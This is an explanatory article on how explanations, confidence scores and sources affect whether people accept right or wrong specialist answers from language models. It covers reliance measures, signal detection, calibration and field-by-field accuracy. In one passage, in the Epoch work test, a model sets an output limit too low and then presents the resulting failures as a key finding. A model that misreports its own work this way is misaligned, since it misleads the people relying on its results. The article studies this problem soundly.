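# Explanations and confidence indicators for specialist answers from language models: do they help people judge what they cannot check?

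## Judging an answer you cannot check

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer questions on almost any subject, including medicine, law and science. Many of the people who ask do not know enough to tell whether an answer is right. Developers try to help by showing reasons for the answer, an indication of how certain it is, or a list of sources. Researchers in human-computer interaction run experiments to test whether people who see these additions accept more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones.

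Medical questions are a common case. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, found that a quarter of US adults use chatbots to work out what is causing their symptoms, and that 15% use them to help decide whether to go to a doctor. A woman with a headache and blurred vision, for example, might be told by a chatbot that she probably has a migraine and should rest in a dark room. Migraine can disturb vision, but so can conditions that need treatment the same day, and she has neither the training nor the tests to tell them apart. She could spend a night in an emergency department unnecessarily if she rejects a correct answer, or stay at home when she needs urgent treatment if she accepts a wrong one.

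In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) gave 115 people written scenarios of this kind. When the chatbot gave an inaccurate reply about a headache with visual disturbance, 36% of participants agreed that it was accurate, 42% disagreed and the rest were neutral. For two accurate replies about the same complaint, 80% and 70% agreed. Participants could therefore tell accurate replies from the inaccurate one to some extent. These figures are rough because Denecke and Gabarron judged the replies' accuracy themselves, without a clinician's check. What could the chatbot show beside its answer that would lead such readers to accept it when it is right and reject it when it is wrong?

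Interfaces offer three main aids. An explanation gives reasons for the answer, for example that migraine often causes blind spots that fade within an hour. It is meant to help the reader notice when those reasons conflict with something she knows, such as how long her own symptoms have lasted. A confidence indicator is a percentage, label, highlight or phrase that estimates how likely the answer is to be right. She needs no medical knowledge to read it, but it helps only if the stated confidence matches how often such answers are right. Sources are links or citations to documents outside the model, such as a hospital's page on migraine. They let her check the claim against someone else's account, provided she opens them and they support what the chatbot wrote.

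All three depend on the aid looking different, on average, beside a right answer than beside a wrong one. A fluent explanation that would accompany either answer doesn't help the reader judge, however much she likes reading it.

### Four outcomes

An answer is right or wrong, and the reader accepts or rejects it. The letters below stand for how often each combination occurs.

| | Reader accepts | Reader rejects |
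|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | A: appropriate reliance | B: underreliance |
| Answer is wrong | C: overreliance | D: appropriate rejection |

Reliance here means adopting the model's answer as one's own. Four measures follow from the counts:

- Overreliance rate = C ÷ (C + D), the share of wrong answers that the reader accepts.
- Underreliance rate = B ÷ (A + B), the share of right answers that the reader rejects.
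- Accuracy = (A + D) ÷ (A + B + C + D), the share of the reader's judgements that are correct.
- False trust = C ÷ (A + C), the share of accepted answers that are wrong.

Overreliance attracts the most attention because the harm can be dramatic. Tanatarova (2026), in *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare*, reports that a Florida man sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleging that he nearly died after a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, because ChatGPT's advice discouraged him from getting treatment. No court has yet tested that allegation. But underreliance can do just as much harm, because someone with a clot who ignores a chatbot's correct advice to go to hospital also goes without treatment.

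The overreliance rate and false trust are easy to confuse because both count wrong answers that the reader accepted, but they have different denominators. The overreliance rate is the share of the model's wrong answers that the reader accepted. False trust is the share of the reader's accepted answers that are wrong. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) introduced false trust as a measure for experiments on explanations. Neither measure is enough alone, because a reader who rejects nearly everything can score very well on both while rejecting most of the correct answers.

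Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found several competing sets of measures for whether people rely on a model's advice appropriately. In 20 of the 22, participants first answered the question themselves, then saw the model's advice and could change their answer. Many researchers who use this design count only the cases where the first answer and the advice differ, because a person who is already right and sees the model agree has not had to judge anything. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, used these disagreements to calculate how often people switched to advice that would improve their answer, and how often they kept their own answer when it would not.

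That method suits a student checking homework better than it suits the woman with the headache, who has no diagnosis of her own. For her, counting over all answers makes more sense. Overreliance rates from the two designs are not comparable, because leaving out the cases of agreement changes the denominator.

### Accepting more, or judging better

An explanation or confidence indicator can make readers more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong. It can also help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Either effect may increase how often readers accept right answers, so a study that reports only that rate can't show whether their judgment improved.

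Psychologists separate the two with signal detection theory, a framework for measuring how well an observer picks out a signal from noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people who look for faulty AI outputs, and Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, to people who take advice from AI. The measure of discrimination, pronounced "d-prime", is

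d' = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about +1 and 16% becomes about −1. Suppose that every answer gives the reader some impression of how plausible it is. Right answers seem more plausible on average, but some wrong answers seem more plausible than some right ones, and she accepts any answer that passes her threshold. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) sets out the standard model, in which d' is the distance between the average plausibility of right answers and that of wrong ones, measured in standard deviations. A d' of 0 means that she accepts wrong answers as often as right ones. Someone who accepts 69% of right answers and 31% of wrong ones has a d' of about 1, and someone who accepts 84%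 and 16% has a d' of about 2.

The response bias c measures the threshold and equals minus half the sum of the same two z values. A negative c means the reader leans towards accepting answers, and a positive c means she leans towards rejecting them.

In an invented example, a reader who sees only answers accepts 60% of the right ones and 38% of the wrong ones, which gives a d' of 0.56 and a c close to zero. When the developer adds an explanation to every answer, she accepts 75% of the right ones and 55% of the wrong ones, which gives a d' of 0.55 and a c of −0.40. She accepts more answers but is no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. A different aid that led her to accept 75% of right answers but only 30% of wrong ones would have improved her discrimination, raising d' to 1.20.

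Real people are not good at telling right advice from wrong advice either. Berger and colleagues pooled 10 datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks ranging from diagnosing skin lesions to spotting deepfake videos. Most of the AI systems were specialised classifiers, not chatbots. When the advice contradicted a person's own view, people adopted it 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong, a d' of roughly 0.4. They also tended to reject advice, which meant losing a lot of correct answers because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

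So a general shift towards acceptance is not always bad. In one of the datasets, people trying to identify fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time on their own, close to chance, while the AI was right 87% of the time. Berger and colleagues calculated that participants could have improved a lot by taking more of the advice, without getting better at judging it. However, that gain would have come entirely from the AI's accuracy and would have disappeared with a worse system.

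### The effect of the model's error rate

False trust depends on the model as well as on the reader. Let p be the share of the model's answers that are right, h the share of right answers the reader accepts, and f the share of wrong answers she accepts. Then

False trust = (1 − p)f ÷ [ph + (1 − p)f]

The reader with the explanations accepts 75% of right answers and 55% of wrong ones. If she sees 2,000 answers and the model is right half the time, she accepts 750 right answers and 550 wrong ones, so 42% of the answers she accepts are wrong. If the model is right 95% of the time, she accepts 1,425 right answers and 55 wrong ones, so about 4% are wrong. The difference comes entirely from the model's accuracy, because she accepts right and wrong answers at the same rates in both cases. The next table compares her with the two other invented cases.

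| | Answer only | Explanation that only persuades | Aid that improves judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 60% | 75% | 75% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 38% | 55% | 30% |
| d' | 0.56 | 0.55 | 1.20 |
| Model right 50% of the time: false trust | 38.8% | 42.3% | 28.6% |
| Model right 50% of the time: reader's accuracy | 61.0% | 60.0% | 72.5% |
| Model right 95% of the time: false trust | 3.2% | 3.7% | 2.1% |
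| Model right 95% of the time: reader's accuracy | 60.1% | 73.5% | 74.8% |

When the model is right half the time, the persuasive explanation barely changes the reader's accuracy, because the extra right answers she accepts and the extra wrong ones cancel out. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that accuracy can stay level like this while a reader's threshold for accepting answers shifts. When the model is right 95% of the time, the same explanation raises her accuracy by more than 13 points and looks nearly as good as the aid that improves judgement. She would still be more accurate, at 95%, if she accepted every answer without reading it.

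This is why experimenters plant errors. Palod and colleagues made half of the answers in their study wrong, reasoning that every kind of explanation would seem to perform well with a near-perfect model. Bo and colleagues also gave good and bad advice equally often on their logic questions, but they caution that this does not reflect the model's real performance. Planting errors also keeps the sample to a practical size. At an error rate of 5%, a participant who judges 20 answers sees one wrong answer on average, so measuring how people treat wrong answers would take a very large sample.

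Planting errors is a sound way to study judgement, but the headline percentages then depend on the share of wrong answers in the experiment. A finding that 42% of accepted answers were wrong does not mean that users of a current model are wrong about 42% of what they accept. Accuracy figures do not carry over either, as the table shows. The acceptance rates for right answers and for wrong answers can carry over, at least as a first estimate. Studies need to report these two rates separately so that readers can recalculate false trust and accuracy for a model with a different error rate.

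Even these two figures may change as models improve. People who see a mistake in every other answer probably become warier than people who see one a month. The mistakes a stronger model still makes may also be harder to spot than a weaker model's, in which case experiments on older models would overstate how well people catch them.

### Why ratings are not enough

Asking people how much they trust a model, or how helpful they find it, is much easier than counting how many of its answers they accept. In the survey by Kikuchi and colleagues, 47% of people who used chatbots for health information called it extremely or very helpful and another 48% called it somewhat helpful, but the survey did not test whether any of it was right. Users seem to judge helpfulness and accuracy separately. In an earlier survey from the same centre, reported by Healthcare Dive, only 18% rated chatbots as extremely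 or very accurate on health, while nearly half found them very convenient.

People can rate answers highly even when the answers are poor. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 300 laypeople, using answers from a language model that is now old. Four physicians had graded the answers beforehand. Participants said they would tend to follow the low-accuracy answers, which they rated about as valid and trustworthy as answers written by doctors. When asked to guess whether a doctor or an AI had written a reply, they were right about half the time, and they rated their confidence at around 4 out of 5 whether or not they were right.

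People sometimes rate an AI's help more highly when they make more errors with it. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified samples with help from a biased AI. Those who accepted its biased advice more freely, and so made more errors, also tended to find it more helpful (a correlation of 0.43). Palod and colleagues found a similar pattern with reasoning traces, the text a model generates before answering. Where participants called the trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged only 56% correctly, compared with 67% judged correctly where they called it unhelpful.

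Ratings still have some value. In Denecke and Gabarron's scenarios, trust in inaccurate advice was about two points lower on a seven-point scale than trust in accurate advice, which is a large gap. They could see it only because they had collected a rating for every answer and knew which answers they counted as wrong. An average trust score over all answers would not have shown it.

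## How model accuracy differs between fields, and what people expect

False trust depends heavily on the model's error rate, which varies between fields and between tasks within one field. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash and then about a rental contract faces a different risk of a wrong answer each time, although both replies may read equally well. Users therefore have to guess where a model is accurate, and they tend to guess as they would about a person.

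### Accuracy by field and by task

Mathematics is one of the strongest fields. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model, released in 2026, scored 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. OpenAI also reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of carrying out tasks in ordinary computer programs. The model scored 65% on work taken from the staff of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. These tests measure different things, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

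The Epoch test used real work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The graders applied the standards they would apply to an employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 came joint first, each meeting 65% of the criteria on average. Both did better on coding and data analysis than on tasks that required judgement.

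Hong and colleagues would have rejected or revised the models' work on every task if a person had submitted it, so a score of 65% does not mean that the models completed two thirds of the tasks. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An experienced researcher would probably suspect the setup, but a layperson reading the write-up would see only a numerical result.

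In November 2026, Epoch tested six newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its index of general capability. None met Epoch's standard for employees (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The tasks come from a single research organisation, so the result may not hold for a hospital or a law firm.

GDPx, a benchmark from the commercial research firm SemiAnalysis, is broader, with 206 tasks in 11 fields that include law, finance, biology and chip design. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first with 19.3% and Fable 5.2 second with 16.4%. The tasks are deliberately hard, so these scores do not show how often a model gets ordinary questions wrong. Kan and colleagues single out law and finance as extremely difficult, and by default their graders give no partial credit in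 either. In biology and cybersecurity, developers' safety filters sometimes stop a model from attempting a task, which lowers its score. A refusal is much less of a problem than a confident mistake for someone deciding whether to believe an answer, but an overall score does not separate the two.

Even the ranking of models changes with the field. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch's mathematics index but scored 164 on the software index, below Fable 5.1's 167. Choosing "the best model" therefore only partly helps a user with questions in several fields.

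Model accuracy can differ as much within a field as between fields. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's own figures on AI research, which show that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

In a contrasting example from medicine, the cases were identical and only the question changed. For an Oxford trial reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues had three doctors write ten scenarios and agree on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain each case. Bean and colleagues then gave the full scenarios to three models that were current in 2024 and collected 60 responses per model for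 each scenario.

| Model, working alone | Named at least one relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 55.5% |

Part of the gap comes from the scoring. A model had to name only one condition on the doctors' list, but its course of action had to match theirs exactly, which a random guess would do 20% of the time. The scoring can't explain why Llama 3 ranked first at naming conditions but last at choosing a course of action.

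Suppose a reader accepts 75% of right answers and 55% of wrong ones, like the reader of persuasive explanations in the earlier example. With Llama 3, fewer than 1% of the conditions she accepted would be wrong, but 43% of the courses of action she accepted would be. She might well get both in the same reply. A single label such as "this model is accurate on medical questions" would mislead her about the course of action, which matters most. A confidence score can mislead her in the same way if it is reliable for one kind of question but not another.

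### Why accuracy is uneven

A language model first learns by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. Facts that appear there often, in many wordings, are easier to learn than facts that appear in only a few specialist papers. A model is therefore likely to be more accurate about common conditions, such as migraine, than about rare ones.

An experiment on questions about Alzheimer's disease and type 2 diabetes fits this account. In *Domain-Specific Knowledge Graphs in RAG-Enhanced Healthcare LLMs*, Anuyah, Kaushik and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with and without facts extracted from research abstracts. On 100 questions about the two diseases together, the larger models often did as well or better without the facts, which suggests that they had already learned much of what they needed. Smaller models gained more from the facts when they closely matched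 the question. Loosely related facts often lowered accuracy.

Developers then train the model further by having it attempt problems and rewarding the successful attempts. This works best when a computer can check success. A program can compare a numerical answer with the known solution, or run the model's code against a set of tests, and it can do so millions of times at little cost. No program can check in the same way whether a legal strategy was wise or whether a patient should have waited until morning. For such questions, developers use human raters or other models to grade the answers, and both can reward an answer that only looks good.

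In medicine and law, licensing exams come with answer keys, so developers can train a model on exam-style questions with a clear reward. Advice to a particular patient or client usually has no answer key, and its results may not be known for months. High exam scores are therefore weak evidence of the quality of a model's advice, even within the same profession.

Open-ended tasks add a further difficulty because they involve many decisions, and nobody has spelled out what a good result looks like. If a task takes 20 steps and the model has an independent 97% chance of getting each one right, it completes the task without a mistake only 54% of the time. The model may notice and fix some errors, but it needs a sign that something has gone wrong, such as a failed software test. When Hong and colleagues asked Fable 5.1 to design a graphic in Epoch's style, it produced a cluttered chart, which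 gives no such sign.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They question forecasts that AI will soon automate AI research, because most of the evaluations behind them use tasks where success is easy to verify, and AI has improved fastest on those tasks. When they had frontier agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. If they are right, benchmark scores give the public an increasingly inflated impression of how well models handle questions that have no answer key.

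Other evidence also points to a gap. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training method as good as a recently published human one that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The improvement was easy to measure, so a lack of checkable results can't be the whole explanation, and the agents also had to come up with an idea worth testing.

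It is less clear whether the gap is growing. Showing that would take repeated measurements of both kinds of task, but Kapoor and colleagues describe their reviewers' verdicts as first results. Models are also improving on some professional work. The top GDPx score rose from 12% to 19.3% during November 2026, and Epoch dropped one basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt.

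### The jagged frontier

In the best-known experiment on AI's uneven ability, from 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it. They coined the phrase "jagged technological frontier" for the irregular boundary between tasks that AI does well and tasks that seem equally hard but that it does badly.

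Some of the consultants worked on 18 small tasks that GPT-4 was good at, such as proposing ideas and writing marketing copy for the launch of a new shoe. Consultants who had GPT-4 completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated more than 40% higher in quality.

The others had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The researchers designed this problem so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. The figures looked sufficient on their own, but details in the interviews changed the conclusion. About 84% of consultants reached the right answer without AI, compared with about 70% with GPT-4 and about 60% with GPT-4 plus the introduction.

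These were professionals working in their own field, and most could solve the problem unaided, so some of those with GPT-4 must have adopted a wrong answer they would have avoided without it. Graders also rated the AI users' written recommendations more highly, even when they were wrong, so a client who judged the work by its presentation would have been misled.

The researchers chose the brand problem because GPT-4 failed at it, so the experiment can't show how often consultants meet such problems, and it provides little evidence about which tasks are beyond models now. Many of the same researchers published another experiment in 2025, with 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble, and found that individuals with AI developed product ideas about as good as those of two-person teams without it. That study measured the benefits of AI on suitable work and included no task chosen to be too hard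 for the model.

Ethan Mollick, who worked on both experiments, still finds the frontier jagged. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he judges the model to be close to most human experts at most intellectual computer work, but well behind them in some important areas. He writes that this unevenness is harder to describe because it no longer shows up as simple errors or invented facts. That change improves accuracy, but users who have learned to look for obvious blunders may find the remaining mistakes harder to notice.

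### How people guess what a model can do

People often infer one ability from another. Someone who solves a hard calculus problem can almost certainly add fractions, because students learn fractions first. A doctor who recognises a dangerous condition normally knows how urgent it is. Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan call this kind of inference the "human generalization function" and measured it in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024).

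Researchers showed participants a question and told them that a person or a language model had answered it correctly or incorrectly. Participants then judged whether the same person or model would get a different question right. The researchers collected nearly 19,000 of these judgements across 79 tasks, drawn from standard tests in subjects such as law, medicine and mathematics. They used the judgements to build a statistical model that predicts how seeing one answer changes people's expectations about another.

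Vafa and colleagues then simulated what would happen if people used language models according to those expectations. In the simulation, a user gives the model a question only when she is confident enough that it will answer correctly, and she requires more confidence when mistakes would do more harm. This let the researchers score each model on the questions people would give it, instead of on a whole benchmark.

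On that measure, GPT-4 could do worse than smaller models when mistakes counted heavily, although it was more accurate overall. People who saw its good answers expected it to succeed on related questions that it then got wrong. With a weaker model, people saw more mistakes and so avoided more of the questions it would have got wrong. The simulation leaves out much of real use, such as checking answers and learning from experience, and newer models will fail on different questions. Even so, it shows how a more accurate model can leave people worse off on the questions they choose to ask.

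The inference fails because a model does not acquire skills in the order that people do. Its abilities depend on what its training data covered and what its developers could reward, so its success on a hard problem is weaker evidence that it can solve an easier-looking one than the same success would be for a person. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored nearly perfectly on research mathematics but mistook its own faulty setup for a discovery.

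Tests on earlier models had similar results. Alsagheer, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *From General Reasoning to Domain Expertise*, gave six models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, 1,000 bar exam questions and 240 puzzles about logic and probability. One puzzle asks whether a man is more likely to be a professor, or a professor who also plays the piano. The first must be at least as likely, because it includes the second. They found only limited transfer between legal skill and general reasoning, though six models are too few to establish a precise relationship. A client would not expect a lawyer who had passed the bar to get the piano question wrong.

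Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux have since examined what drives these expectations in a series of experiments. Their participants assumed that what is hard for people is hard for AI. As a result, they read too much into an AI's failures on easy tasks and its successes on difficult ones. In a field experiment with a chatbot for parents, users lost more trust after unhelpful answers that were far from what a person might have said than after equally unhelpful answers that were closer. These errors can cause underreliance as well as overreliance. For example, a user who sees a chatbot miscount the letters in a word may ignore its correct advice to see a doctor.

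### The Oxford trial with the public

The Oxford trial shows how much accuracy can be lost when people use a model. Bean and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked each to imagine being the patient in one or two of the ten medical scenarios. Participants had to choose a course of action and name the conditions behind their choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, which for most meant a search engine or their own knowledge.

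Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. Participants who used them did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming one than they did. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. Their users did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group. All the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

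Much of the loss occurred before the models could give good advice. In the conversations, they mentioned a relevant condition only 66% to 73% of the time, depending on the model, because they no longer had the full case. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant's first message left out necessary information. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. A doctor would have asked about the missing details, since patients often don't know which symptoms matter.

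The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One received advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other to seek emergency care.

An even larger loss came after the models replied. About two thirds of the conversations contained a relevant condition, but only about half as many final answers did. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct. Participants could add their own ideas, so the comparison isn't exact, but choosing at random from the models' suggestions would have produced a list almost as accurate. When explaining their choice, two participants seemed to treat the chatbot like a person, and one said it had "seemed pretty confident". Another participant held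 back a symptom and used it later to test the conditions the model proposed.

An explanation or confidence indicator would mainly address this last loss, by helping people choose among suggestions. It could do less when the user left out a symptom. A confidence score tested on complete case descriptions would probably be too high for the partial ones that real users type. An explanation might help if it included the model's assumptions, because the user could then correct them. The trial tested neither aid.

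Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and today's models are much stronger. Models that ask better questions might recover some of the lost information. The researchers consider it unclear whether higher scores on medical tests will also mean better results for users or only widen the gap between what a model can do alone and what people achieve with it.

Standard tests would not have revealed the problem. Models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about conditions for which participants using them scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with language models playing patients, a cheaper method that some developers use. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants, and found different scenarios difficult.

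## How confidence scores are produced and tested

People are poor at guessing where a model is accurate, so a reliable confidence score beside each answer could help them. Every confidence indicator starts from a score between 0 and 100%. Developers can derive this score from the probabilities the model computes as it writes, ask the model for a number, measure how often it gives the same answer when asked again, or train a classifier to predict mistakes.

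### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the answer is a single letter, so a developer can take the probabilities of A, B, C and D, rescale them to add up to 100%, and use the highest as the confidence score. This takes almost no extra computation, because the model calculates the probabilities anyway.

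Free-text answers are harder to score. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so long sentences score low whatever they claim. If every token has a probability of 90%, a five-token answer scores 59% and a 20-token answer scores 12%. Averaging over the tokens corrects for length but not for wording. A model might divide its probability among "migraine", "a migraine attack" and "probably migraine", and each phrase would then score low although all three make the same claim. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of average on open models of the time and found that it was a poor guide to whether a free-text answer was right, even in stronger models.

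Reasoning traces can also make token probabilities misleading. Before a model writes its final letter, the trace may already contain "so the answer should be C", and the model then gives C a very high probability whether or not the reasoning was sound. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, a study of 11 models from 2024 and 2025. They also couldn't get usable token probabilities from some of the commercial models.

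### Asking the model for a number

A developer can ask the model to give the probability that its answer is correct. The model writes a figure such as "85%" as ordinary text, so the method works with any chatbot. In a variant, the developer shows the model its own answer and asks whether it is true or false. The confidence score is the probability of the token "True" divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False".

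A model can state a percentage without calculating it. Models learn from human writing, and people often express too much confidence about unfamiliar subjects. Michael and colleagues suggest that later training can increase this overconfidence if raters prefer confident answers. On one of their tests, the ordinary chat models gave confidence scores that were multiples of 5% in 91% of cases, much as people favor round numbers.

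In 2024, Miao Xiong and colleagues found that confidence scores from models up to GPT-4 were often too high. The methods they tried for producing the scores worked poorly on questions that needed professional knowledge.

In the newer study, Michael and colleagues found that models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. The gap depended on difficulty. In one test, each model guessed a person's age at death from their sex and current age, then stated the probability that the guess was within a given number of years. Official US life tables supplied the true probability. When the guess had to be within one year, the models stated 34% on average, but the true chance was under 10%. When it had to be within 20 years, they stated 81% and the true chance was 92%. Stated confidence rose as the task got easier, but by much less than the true probability did. Psychologists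 have long observed the same pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect.

### Agreement among repeated answers

Models usually choose tokens with some randomness, so a question can produce different answers. A developer can ask the same question ten times and use the share of replies that agree with the main answer as the confidence score.

Free-text replies need grouping by meaning first, an approach that Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues developed. A second model compares the replies in pairs and puts those that make the same claim together. Suppose that seven of ten replies mean migraine, two mean cluster headache and one means stroke. Migraine then scores 70%. The developer can also compute the entropy of the groups, a measure of how spread out they are:

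Entropy = −Σ p × ln(p)

Here p is the share of replies in each group. The entropy is 0 when all the replies agree, 0.80 in this example, and 2.30 when all ten differ.

Generating ten replies takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, and grouping them takes up to 45 comparisons. The score also depends on how much randomness the developer allows. With no randomness, the model gives the same reply every time, so the score is always 100%.

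More seriously, a model can make the same mistake every time. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), all eight candidate answers agreed on 42 cardiology questions from a medical exam, and 14% of those unanimous answers were wrong. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found that agreement was almost useless on specialist medical questions because the model tended to repeat the same wrong answer. Agreement is evidence that an answer was not a random slip, but it can't show that the model learned a fact wrongly.

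### Classifiers trained on graded answers

To train a classifier, a developer collects questions with known answers, has the model answer them and marks each reply right or wrong. The classifier, a separate program, then learns to predict these marks. Its input can be the text of the question and reply, or the model's internal activity, which is the lists of numbers the model computes as it processes the text. A small classifier that reads this activity and leaves the model unchanged is called a probe.

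A classifier trained on graded answers can pick up warning signs that are missing from the model's stated confidence. But graded answers are expensive in fields where only experts can grade. The classifier may also learn which topics the model often gets wrong, without learning to recognise a wrong answer within a topic.

### Calibration error and ROC area

Researchers mainly test confidence scores for calibration and for discrimination. To measure calibration, they sort answers into groups with similar confidence, often ten groups each covering 10 percentage points, and compare the average confidence in each group with the share of answers that are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of the groups:

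ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or ROC area. The curve plots the share of right answers that score above a threshold against the share of wrong answers that do, for every possible threshold. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An area of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

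The next table applies three invented scores to the same ten answers, six of them right.

| | Score A | Score B | Score C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four right answers | 90% | 60% | 99% |
| Two right answers | 60% | 60% | 99% |
| One wrong answer | 90% | 60% | 98% |
| Three wrong answers | 60% | 60% | 98% |
| ECE | 0.15 | 0 | 0.39 |
| ROC area | 0.71 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Brier score | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.38 |

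Score A is 90% for five answers, of which four (80%) are right, a gap of 10 points. It is 60% for the other five, of which two (40%) are right, a gap of 20 points. Each group holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15. For the ROC area, there are 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer scores higher in 12 pairs and ties in 10. Each tie counts as half, so the area is (12 + 5) ÷ 24 = 0.71.

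Score B is perfectly calibrated, because it gives every answer 60% and 60% of the answers are right, but it doesn't help the reader tell which ones are right. Score C separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, giving 99% to the right ones and 98% to the wrong ones, but a reader who sees 98% beside a wrong answer will probably believe it. A developer with some graded answers could fix C by converting 99% to 100% and 98% to 0%. No such conversion could make B separate right answers from wrong ones, because B gives them all the same number.

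In a comparison by Kapoor and colleagues, confidence scores from repeated sampling were fairly well calibrated but weak at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. Confidence numbers stated by the model separated them better but were poorly calibrated.

ECE also depends on how researchers group the answers. If one group contains both overconfident and underconfident answers, the errors cancel, so broader groups can make the score look better. The Brier score avoids grouping by averaging the squared difference between each answer's confidence and its outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower score is better, but a model can also lower its score just by getting more answers right.

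### Calibrated on average and wrong in every field

Suppose a model shows 80% confidence beside every answer. Two thirds of its users' questions are general, and it gets 95% of those right. The other third are specialist, and it gets 50% of those right. Out of 300 answers, 190 general and 50 specialist answers are right, which makes 240, or exactly 80%, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero.

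A confidence score can be perfectly calibrated overall and still be wrong for every field. Suppose that 80% of all answers marked 80% are correct, but the figure is 50% for specialist questions and 95% for general ones. If people with specialist questions accept every answer marked 80%, half of the answers they accept will be wrong. People with general questions see a score that is 15 points too low, which may lead them to reject good answers.

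The developer could show 95% confidence on every general answer and 50% on every specialist one. The scores would then be calibrated in both fields, and the overall ROC area would rise from 0.50 to 0.81. But a doctor who asks only specialist questions would see 50% every time. She would learn that the field is risky, but not which answers to reject, because the ROC area within her field would still be 0.50. Calibration and ROC area therefore both need testing within each field.

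Even within a single field, confidence scores can match accuracy on average while being too high for some answers and too low for others. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) examined computer-security answers with scores between 70% and 80%, after correcting the scores by topic. Average confidence was 76%, and 75% of the answers were right. But when the model had considered several plausible answers in its reasoning trace, only 50% were right, compared with 91% of the rest, although average confidence was about 76% in both groups.

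### Recent measurements by field

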